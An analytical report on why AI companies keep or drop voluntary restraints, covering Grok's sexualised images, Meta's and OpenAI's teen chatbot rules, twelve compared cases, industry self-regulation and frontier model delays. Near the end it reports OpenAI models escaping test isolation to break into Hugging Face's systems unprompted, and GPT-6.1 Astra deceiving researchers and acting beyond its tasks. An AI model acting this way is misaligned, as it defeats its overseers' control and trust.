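Musk had long promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, and in July 2025 xAI added a romantic companion called Ani. She was an animated young woman in a short black dress who talked aloud, flirted, and became more sexual as the user gained her affection. At first, users needed a subscription of about $30 a month. Apple's App Store listed the Grok app as suitable for children aged 12 and over.

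xAI followed in August with an image and video generator that had a "spicy" setting. A reporter at The Verge asked it for a video of Taylor Swift, without requesting nudity, and got one in which she was topless. xAI's written policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

These choices make sense for a company in xAI's position. ChatGPT had far more users, so xAI had to give people a reason to switch. xAI also had fewer cautious business customers to offend than OpenAI did. In the earlier example's terms, xAI probably expected a larger profit relative to its size (V) and a smaller cost of release (D).

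The damage was greater than Ani alone would have suggested. In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began replying to photos of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often right below the original picture.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images on X over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated there in that time. The New York Times gave a more cautious estimate for a nine-day period, finding that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women.

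The campaign group's estimate for children is less certain than its other figure. Each image in the sample represented 230 others, so the estimate of 23,000 is based on about 100 images, and the true number could be a fifth higher or lower by chance alone. "Sexualised" also covers images of people in underwear or swimwear, which are often legal. Counting images can't show how many of the people in them were real or had consented. But even if only one in ten of the Times's images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

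xAI tightened its rules in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok on X to paying subscribers, which angered the British government because it seemed to turn the abuse into a premium service. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, for subscribers as well. These measures did not fully work. In early February Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok and said that the people in them had not consented. Grok sexualised the pictures in most of the attempts. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused similar requests.

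### How governments and app stores responded

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the first reports, and both restored access within a month, after xAI gave assurances. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January. California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. In early February, French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris.

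Such investigations are slow. The European Commission opened its first case against X under the same law in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. No regulator appears to have fined xAI or X over the Grok images before OpenAI shelved adult mode in March.

Apple and Google could have acted much faster, because most people get Grok and X through their app stores. Both stores forbid apps that produce sexual content of this kind, and on 9 January three Democratic senators asked the companies to remove Grok and X until Musk fixed the problem. Neither company appears to have done so. Removing X would have started a fight with Musk and cut off a network that hundreds of millions of people use for other purposes. Those concerns would not have protected a small app that did the same thing.

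Countries therefore got results within days by blocking the service or threatening to, but the slower investigations may have more effect on what xAI does next. xAI restricted pictures of real people but never withdrew from sexual content altogether, and it kept selling Ani.

### Meta's rules for children and Microsoft's refusal

Meta's case was worse than xAI's in that its written rules allowed the behaviour. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

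Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later it said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, and it limited which characters teenagers could talk to. In October it promised controls to let parents turn off private chats with characters. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready.

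Each step went further than the last, and each came after bad publicity or as a court date approached. This resembles Character.AI's record more than OpenAI's. Meta had apparently decided that romantic chat with minors was acceptable, and reversed that decision only when outsiders read the rule.

In October 2025, nine days after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's consumer AI business at the time, said at a conference that erotica was "just not a service we're going to provide" and that other companies would build it. He had argued in an essay that August that companies should not build AI that seems conscious, because people would become attached to it and start demanding rights for it. He saw flirtatious avatars as a step toward such AI.

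Suleyman's refusal was clearer than most promises in this field because he set no date or condition for ending it. Microsoft also gave up little revenue by refusing, since it earns most of its money from businesses, and few of them want an office assistant that flirts with employees. It owned about 27% of OpenAI as well, so it would have shared in any profit from adult mode without putting its own name on the product.

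Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, objected to treating erotica and romance as the same. In a post quoted by 404 Media, she said she was more worried about romantic relationships, because they could make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company in many ways". Leaving a chatbot you love is harder than closing an erotic story. Someone in love with a chatbot may pay whatever the company charges and, like Replika's users in 2023, will suffer if the company changes the model.

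Altman had announced in the same week that ChatGPT would act more like a friend for adults who wanted that, and OpenAI went on to offer warmer personalities while it delayed the erotica. If Askell is right, OpenAI held back the less dangerous of the two. It is much easier to write a content rule against explicit text than one against affection.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI did try to write the second kind of rule for teenagers. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it automatically gives to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system judges to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version blocks romantic and sexual chat. According to Fortune (2026), it also bars the model from suggesting that it has feelings for the user, is conscious or experiences emotions. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told the magazine that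 her team had looked for cues that might "make a teenager kind of develop a relationship to it".

This goes further than a ban on erotica or Character.AI's separate 2024 model for teenagers, because it treats the attachment itself as the danger, as Askell and Suleyman did.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested the product within weeks. Its researchers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media published on 7 October, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it to them.

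In the tests, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parent received no alert. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), the teen version had mostly dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to prolong a conversation, but it still used other language that invited teenagers to stay, even when they described a crisis. Some protections had become worse since the launch.

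OpenAI disputed the findings and said that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. That may be partly true, because the researchers posed as teenagers on new accounts with no history, and a system that looks for patterns over weeks could miss them while still catching a real child. But a family that signs up today also starts with a new account, so the system could miss their child at first too. Common Sense Media does not habitually oppose OpenAI, since the two had agreed in January 2026 to support a joint ballot measure on children's AI safety in California.

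The rule against sexual role-play probably held up better because it is easier to check. A tester can easily see whether the model has written a sex scene, so engineers can train against it and measure the result. Whether a warm reply encourages dependence is a matter of degree and may become clear only after months of conversation. OpenAI also benefits when people keep talking, and usage falls if engineers remove too much warmth. A company can keep a rule against encouraging dependence in its policy for years after its product has stopped following it, and outsiders won't notice until someone tests the product with a few thousand prompts.

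Adults also get around content rules. 404 Media reported that people were already using Claude, Gemini and other general chatbots for erotic role-play, whether or not the terms allowed it. So shelving erotic chat made erotica harder to get from ChatGPT, but not impossible.

### Did Grok take customers from OpenAI?

If competition works as the sceptics expect, a company that refuses to sell something popular should lose customers to one that sells it. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives a well-known precedent: the VHS video format beat Sony's Betamax partly because Sony restricted adult recordings. (VHS tapes could also record for longer, so historians disagree about how much pornography mattered.)

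There is clearly demand for romantic chat. About one in five American adults had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, according to a Brigham Young University institute cited by Axios. In a survey of 1,012 adults for a counselling practice, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The gap suggests that the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, and neither survey measured whether people would switch chatbots to get erotica.

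Grok's growth gives the sceptics only weak support, because market shares can't show how much of it, if any, came from Ani or the image tools. Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from about 2% in January 2025 to 18% in January 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 81% to 53%, according to estimates by the research firm Apptopia that Reuters reported. Grok gained 4 percentage points between December and January, during the scandal over its images. But Gemini's share rose from 17% to 29% over the same year, and Google does not allow it to write erotica. Grok also had new models and constant promotion on X.

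ChatGPT's share fell, but its weekly users grew from about 800 million in January 2026 to 900 million by March, so new users outnumbered any who left for Grok.

xAI's revenue gives a rough upper limit on how much money OpenAI could have lost. Bloomberg reported that xAI took in about $107 million in the three months to September 2025, the first quarter in which it sold access to Ani. That is about $430 million a year, or about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. OpenAI would have lost that much only if all of that money had come from people who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, and most of xAI's customers surely had other reasons to pay. The limit may have risen since then. Neither company has published how many people subscribe for erotic or romantic chat, or how many ChatGPT users cancelled because they could not get it, so the actual loss is unknown.

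The best available guess is that L, the extra loss when a rival releases a feature, was small for OpenAI. People who wanted an erotic chatbot had little reason to leave ChatGPT, because they could keep using it for work and easily get erotic chat from Grok or a companion app.

xAI's launch seems to have raised D for everyone else. Axios and Engadget both reported that the Grok scandal had alarmed OpenAI's investors. OpenAI planned to allow only erotic text, with no images, voice or video, so its product could not have undressed a stranger's photograph, but investors worried about headlines may not have cared much about the distinction. The scandal can't explain the first delay, which came before it, and the reports rely on unnamed sources. But in January OpenAI was still telling its advisers that it would go ahead, and by the end of March, after the scandal had shown how much damage a launch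 could do, it had shelved the feature.

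## What separated the restraints that held from those that collapsed?

By a rough estimate, OpenAI gave up about 1% of its revenue when it shelved erotic chat, and most of the restraints that lasted cost companies similarly little. Replika's maker, Luka, which earned much of its income from romantic chat, reversed its restraint within seven weeks. The money a company forgoes is a fairly good guide to whether it will keep a restraint in place, but a poor guide to whether the public can get the feature, which depends on who else can sell it. Lawsuits, public pressure and workable safeguards matter too, mainly because they change what a company stands to gain or lose.

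### Twelve restraints compared

In the table, a restraint counts as kept if the company followed the exact wording of its announcement, even where that wording ruled out less than it seemed to.

| Case | Form of restraint | Revenue at stake | Substitutes and how soon they came | Legal exposure | Who applied pressure | Company outcome | Market outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Staged release | Very little | Full-size copy after six months | Low | Researchers who wanted it public | Kept to its plan | Delayed by six months |
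| OpenAI, Voice Engine | Gated access | Unknown, but enough to support ElevenLabs | Already on sale | Moderate, mostly in Illinois | Little visible pressure | Mostly kept; wider access after 21 months | Failed |
| Meta, Voicebox, and Microsoft, VALL-E 2 | Never released | Unknown for Meta; little for Microsoft, which sold other voice cloning | Already on sale | Moderate, mostly in Illinois | Little visible pressure | Kept, but narrow | Failed |
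| OpenAI, Sky voice | Withdrawn after release | Very little | Imitations from free models, already available | High | Johansson and her lawyers | Kept | Mixed; large companies mostly pay for voices |
| Amazon and Microsoft, police face recognition | Customer ban | Close to zero | Already on sale | Low | Staff, investors, civil rights groups | Kept, with gaps for federal agencies | Failed |
| IBM, face recognition | Withdrawn after release | Little or none | Already on sale | Low | Civil rights groups | Kept the wording at most | Failed |
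| Axon, face recognition on body cameras | Never released | Possibly large | None from its main rival | Low | Its ethics board | Kept for six years, then a trial | Mostly held |
| Google, naming strangers | Never released | Small before smart glasses | Weaker ones from 2016 | High in some states | Privacy campaigners | Kept for 15 years | Partly held |
| Meta, NameTag | Never released | Growing with sales of glasses | Weaker ones already on sale | High in some states | Journalists, campaigners, senators | Not launched, but software reached phones | Partly held |
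| Luka, erotic role-play | Withdrawn after release | A large part of its income | Already on sale | Italian order | A regulator for removal, users against | Reversed for earlier customers | Failed |
| Character.AI, open chat for under-18s | Withdrawn for minors | Probably little | Smaller apps within months | High | Bereaved families, regulators | Kept so far | Partly held |
| OpenAI, adult mode | Content rule | About 1% of revenue | Already on sale | High | Advisers, staff, investors | Kept, after a plan to drop it | Failed |

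Luka is the only company here that clearly reversed a restraint after imposing it. More often, a promise covered less than it seemed to. IBM's was limited by the words "general purpose", and Microsoft held back one speech model while selling voice cloning under another name. Market outcomes were much worse, with failures in six of the 12 cases. In all six, someone was already selling the feature when the company held back.

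### How much the promise cost

The explanation that best fits the company outcomes is that restraints held when they gave up little revenue. Amazon and Microsoft gave up almost no revenue from police departments, OpenAI still had four other voices after it withdrew Sky, and Character.AI may have been losing money on the teenagers it turned away. Luka had the most to lose relative to its size, and it reversed its restraint. But IBM took on a British contract that was tiny for its size, so even a little money can lead a company to read its promise narrowly. Axon is an exception in the other direction, since it went six years without a feature that its main customers might well have paid for.

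Promises about military work, which the table doesn't cover, offer another check on the revenue explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models. All four reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defence partnerships, which fits the revenue explanation well. But companies do sometimes turn down money. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

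Revenue is also the hardest column to fill in accurately, because nobody knows what an unreleased product would have earned. A company's decision to give up a market can make that market look small. Potential revenue can also change, as it did for face recognition once smart glasses began to sell.

### Whether someone could sue

In the United States, Amazon leaves face recognition off its doorbells only where laws restrict it, which is the clearest evidence that legal liability matters. OpenAI also withdrew Sky, and Character.AI banned open chat for teenagers, after lawyers got involved.

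Legal liability doesn't explain the police bans. Under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law, Amazon faced less legal risk from selling to police than to shops, yet it refused the police and kept selling to businesses. Liability also didn't stop Meta from preparing NameTag, a face recognition feature, after its settlements over photo tagging, or xAI from releasing an image tool that digitally undressed real people.

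Liability therefore seems able to keep a feature out of a particular place, or to make a company withdraw one quickly, but companies have also held features back when they faced no liability and released them despite the risk of it. Liability works best against a company that has money and controls its product, and has much less effect on a free model that someone has already downloaded.

### What rivals' products changed

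The cases give little support to sceptics who expect a company to abandon its restraint once a rival sells the feature. OpenAI restricted voice cloning for nearly two years while ElevenLabs sold it to the public. Amazon has refused to sell face recognition to police departments for six years, although the market is full of other suppliers. OpenAI shelved erotic chat while xAI was selling Ani. A lack of substitutes explains the market outcomes almost by definition, but it doesn't explain why these companies kept their promises, since rivals were already selling substitutes.

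In the terms of the earlier example, a company's restraint depends on its rivals only if D, the expected cost of release, lies between V, the profit forgone, and V + L, the total loss once a rival launches. If a company keeps holding back after a close rival has launched, its D must be larger than V + L, or its leaders must be refusing on principle, which has the same effect. The police bans, the withdrawal of Sky and the hold on adult mode all fit that description. ElevenLabs and xAI went ahead without waiting for the large companies, which suggests that their D was smaller than V. Luka's D was probably smaller than V too once its customers revolted.

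Only a few cases look conditional on what rivals do. Axon's may be one, since its rival Motorola was also holding back. But Axon began its trial without waiting for Motorola, so its D may instead have fallen as the software became more accurate. Meta's decision about glasses that name strangers may also depend on what other glasses makers do. GPT-2 was conditional in a different way. OpenAI had no customers to lose, but withholding the model prevented less harm once several groups could build the same one.

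No close rival has launched in either of the two commercial cases, so those restraints are untested. The table contains no clear example of a large company that kept holding back after losing many customers to a rival. It does show that a substitute poses little threat merely by existing. Police departments that bought from NEC had mostly never been Amazon's customers, and Ani's users had little reason to give up ChatGPT.

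### Consent checks, licences and age checks

A good safeguard reduces the harm a feature could do and lets a company sell much of what it was holding back without breaking its promise. OpenAI widened access to voice cloning with a technical check that the speaker had consented. Meta paid actors for their voices, and Amazon's doorbells name only people the owner has listed.

Companies without a reliable safeguard have sometimes held back and sometimes launched. OpenAI shelved adult mode after its age checks let too many minors through, and Google has kept its face search off the market for 15 years with no safeguard that would make it acceptable. But other companies have launched with weak safeguards, such as the boxes users tick on voice-cloning services.

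This explanation also makes companies look a little better than they deserve. A promise not to clone a voice without consent is easier to keep than a promise not to sell voice cloning at all, so a company that moves from the second to the first is more likely to score well. The change may still benefit everyone, since people who have lost their speech can get their voices back.

### Who was pushing, and for how long

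Pressure from staff, investors and campaigners explains when companies acted better than it explains how long their restraint lasted. The bans on police use of face recognition all came during the protests of June 2020, and Meta removed the NameTag software a day after WIRED wrote about it. But Amazon's ban continued after public attention had largely moved on, and Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for three years after most of its ethics board resigned.

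The outcome also depended on what the people applying pressure could take away from the company. OpenAI overrode its wellbeing advisers on adult mode but changed its mind after investors reportedly objected too. Pressure can also end a restraint, as when Luka's users used their power to cancel subscriptions to get erotic role-play back.

Some restraints last because the event that was supposed to end them never happens. Microsoft's police ban is the clearest case, and OpenAI's hold on adult mode could last for the same reason. Amazon's ban fits this explanation less well, because its original one-year pause ran out and the company chose to extend it. The explanation doesn't apply to Google's refusal to release face search, which had no end condition, or to GPT-2's staged release, which ended on schedule.

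A restraint probably lasts through inertia only while nobody inside the company minds it much. If sales to police departments had been worth a billion dollars a year to Microsoft, someone there would surely have proposed a different condition by now.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Researchers have studied voluntary promises in other industries for much longer and with far more data. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, created a programme called Responsible Care. A disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. Members assessed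 their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

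Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. This fits the suspicion that some companies join such programmes to deflect criticism, although the heavier polluters may also have had more to learn. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that the programme brought its members no visible benefit than that it did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme had more effect on companies outside it, by drawing critics' attention to them.

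Industry self-regulation worked better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, which found that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American reactors, was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The conditions were unusual because there were few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish any operator that ignored the institute. The institute twice passed its assessment to the commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

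Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly concludes from this research that programmes work better with outside coercion, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The chemical industry moved some way in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

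The AI restraints mostly lack these supports, yet companies kept more of them than the chemical study would suggest. One reason may be that a missing feature is easier to see than chemical waste. Anyone can find out in a minute whether ChatGPT will write a sex scene. A ban on certain customers is much harder to check, which is why the biggest uncertainty about Amazon's promise is what the FBI does with Rekognition. Another reason is cost. Companies in Responsible Care were supposed to spend money on cleaner plants, whereas Amazon only had to turn away a few sheriffs' offices.

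### Scoring the White House commitments

AI companies have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for safety, protect them from theft and label AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well all 16 had kept their commitments.

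The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it met the standard. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

| What Wang and colleagues scored | Result |
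|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest company, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest company, Apple | 13% |
| Average of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group | 74% |
| Average of the other ten companies | 41% |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and pictures | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% |

(The paper also gives 22.9% for protecting weights, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower number.)

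The 92% for labelling overstates how well companies did, because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%. All 16 companies met the standard for reporting what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government. Similarly, in the product cases, companies were most reliable about promises that required them to give up little.

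A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments, so a high score does not prove that the promise made a difference. None of the eight commitments involved giving up a product, so the audit is better evidence of how diligently companies follow through on paperwork and testing than of whether they will forgo sales.

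Later audits are no more encouraging. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. Eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria can't fully explain the low scores. In many frameworks, companies wrote only that they "may consider" an important step, which makes it hard to determine afterwards whether they kept their promises.

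The Future of Life Institute published a newer audit in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, and gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Those views are a reason to treat the letter grades with some caution, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

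Outside checks may be coming. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. As written, the arrangement is closer to the nuclear institute than to the original Responsible Care, but it lacks a regulator that can order a shutdown.

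### A model of a race

Theorists worried about competition between AI developers well before most of these products existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

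A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost. That happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ is at least en. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

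| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Half as much enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

More information can make disaster more likely. If two teams with maximum enmity can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that is only slightly ahead will cut safety to keep its lead.

The cases in the table partly fit the model. Voice cloning and companion apps had many sellers and some of the worst market outcomes, while body cameras and smart glasses had few sellers and better outcomes. OpenAI was willing to release GPT-2 once it knew others had copied it, which also fits the warning about information. But individual companies did not become less careful as they gained rivals. Amazon, for example, kept its ban on police use of its face recognition in a crowded market.

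Some of the model's assumptions don't suit ordinary products. It assumes a race with one winner, but ElevenLabs, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI can all sell voice cloning at once. A company that launches late can still find customers, so the model is too pessimistic about products. It also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else. This is too optimistic, because when a fraudster uses voice-cloning software, the victim loses savings and the company that made the software doesn't. The model also leaves out learning from disasters, though the scandal over Grok's images seems to have made OpenAI's investors more cautious.

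### When firms can trust each other

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines when competing AI companies would all be careful. (Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, later warned about romantic chatbots.) The paper argues that a firm is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do the same and if everyone gains more when all cooperate. Cooperation is also more likely if a firm loses less when rivals cheat, gains less by cheating itself, and suffers more when everyone cheats.

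The V, L and D example can show how much trust a firm needs. Let p be the probability that its rival also holds back. The firm loses V + (1 − p)L on average if it holds back, and D if it releases. With V = 10, L = 15 and D = 18, it should hold back if p is above 7/15, or about 47%. If a new law raises D to 24, it should hold back even if there is only a 7% chance that its rival will. Liability can therefore replace much of the trust the firm would otherwise need. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about medicines. Drug companies also profit from speed, but regulation and liability make them pay for unsafe products, which probably explains why they don't compete by cutting safety.

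The paper states its assumptions openly. To study a bad case, it treats companies as if they cared only about profit, though the researchers did not believe this. It also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, that the line between cooperating and cheating is clear, and that companies understand what their rivals are doing.

The cases raise doubts about all of these except the first. OpenAI and xAI entered the voice-cloning market years after ElevenLabs, and nothing suggests they were too late, though none of the three publishes enough sales figures to be sure. Few restraints were all or nothing. Amazon refused police departments but apparently not the FBI. People still disagree about whether IBM broke its promise, and a rival deciding whether to trust IBM would have had the same trouble telling.

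The larger gap between the theory and the cases is that none of these companies publicly made its restraint depend on a rival's promise. They acted alone, or at the same time under the same pressure, so the cases provide little evidence about whether AI companies could keep an agreement with each other. Companies in other industries seem able to keep such agreements when a regulator backs them, as with the nuclear institute, but seem to struggle without one, as with Responsible Care.

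### What twelve cases can't settle

Twelve rows are not many for testing six explanations. Even if each explanation were only marked present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table could cover at most 12. The rows also aren't independent, because four involve OpenAI, and the police bans and IBM's withdrawal all followed the same protests. A different choice of cases could easily change the ranking.

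People outside the companies also mostly hear about restraints that somebody announced, leaked or broke. Google's face search is on the list because Eric Schmidt talked about it. Other companies may have dropped dangerous products at an early meeting and never mentioned them, which would make restraint more common than it looks. They may also have set limits and later abandoned them without telling anyone, which would make it less reliable.

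The restraints have been in place for very different lengths of time. Google's has lasted 15 years, while OpenAI has held back adult mode for only eight months. Character.AI's ban on open chat for teenagers has lasted a year and may soon come under a new owner. Some of the companies in the "kept" column may still drop their restraints.

The companies had mixed motives in almost every case. OpenAI, for example, had several possible reasons for shelving adult mode, and any one of them might have been enough.

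The effects of law and reputation are particularly hard to separate because lawsuits also attract news coverage. Megan Garcia's case threatened Character.AI with damages and also brought the app to the attention of millions of parents. Amazon's choices come closest to separating the two. The law explains where it sells doorbells that recognise faces, but not why it refused police as customers.

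## What does the record predict for frontier AI capabilities?

Amazon gave up almost nothing when it turned away police departments, but a company that holds back a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, holds back its main product. Anthropic and OpenAI did this several times in 2026 because they feared that criminals would use the models for hacking or the models would not stay within their instructions. None of these limits kept a comparable model from the public for more than nine weeks. Limits on what the public versions will help with, and on who can get a less restricted version, have lasted longer. The earlier cases suggest that companies will find these limits easier to keep.

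### Nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, but declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic published a 244-page model card on what the model could do. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never published such a document for a model it was not selling.

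Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an allow-list that prioritised companies critical to the internet and open-source maintainers. The aim was to let these defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. A short delay may do more good here than it did for voice cloning, because a software company can often repair a known flaw in days, while a bank may need years to replace voiceprints.

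About a week later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refused fewer security requests. It limited access to security professionals it had vetted rather than undercut Anthropic with an unrestricted release.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to any paying customer. The safeguards are meant to stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Approved partners got Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not design to be "safe for general use". *Behold Mythos!* reports a warning from Anthropic that even Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect.

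Anthropic's release was consistent with its April statement, as quoted by the software company WaveSpeed. The company did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but its eventual goal was to let users safely deploy models of that class. Microsoft similarly never sold VALL-E 2 but now sells the kind of voice cloning it demonstrated. Anthropic was more open about its plans than Microsoft, though it alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The engineers may simply have finished the safeguards by then, but the company also had an obvious reason to want its best model on sale.

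### Two delays at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

OpenAI has since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

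On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, a model at that level needs strong safeguards even during development. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time OpenAI had given it to a model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same month, less than eight weeks after the first warning.

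OpenAI dropped the planned October release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a 28 September report by Reuters (2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond the tasks they set.

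That decision was partly restraint and partly quality control. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, but few customers want an assistant that lies to them when it works unsupervised. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

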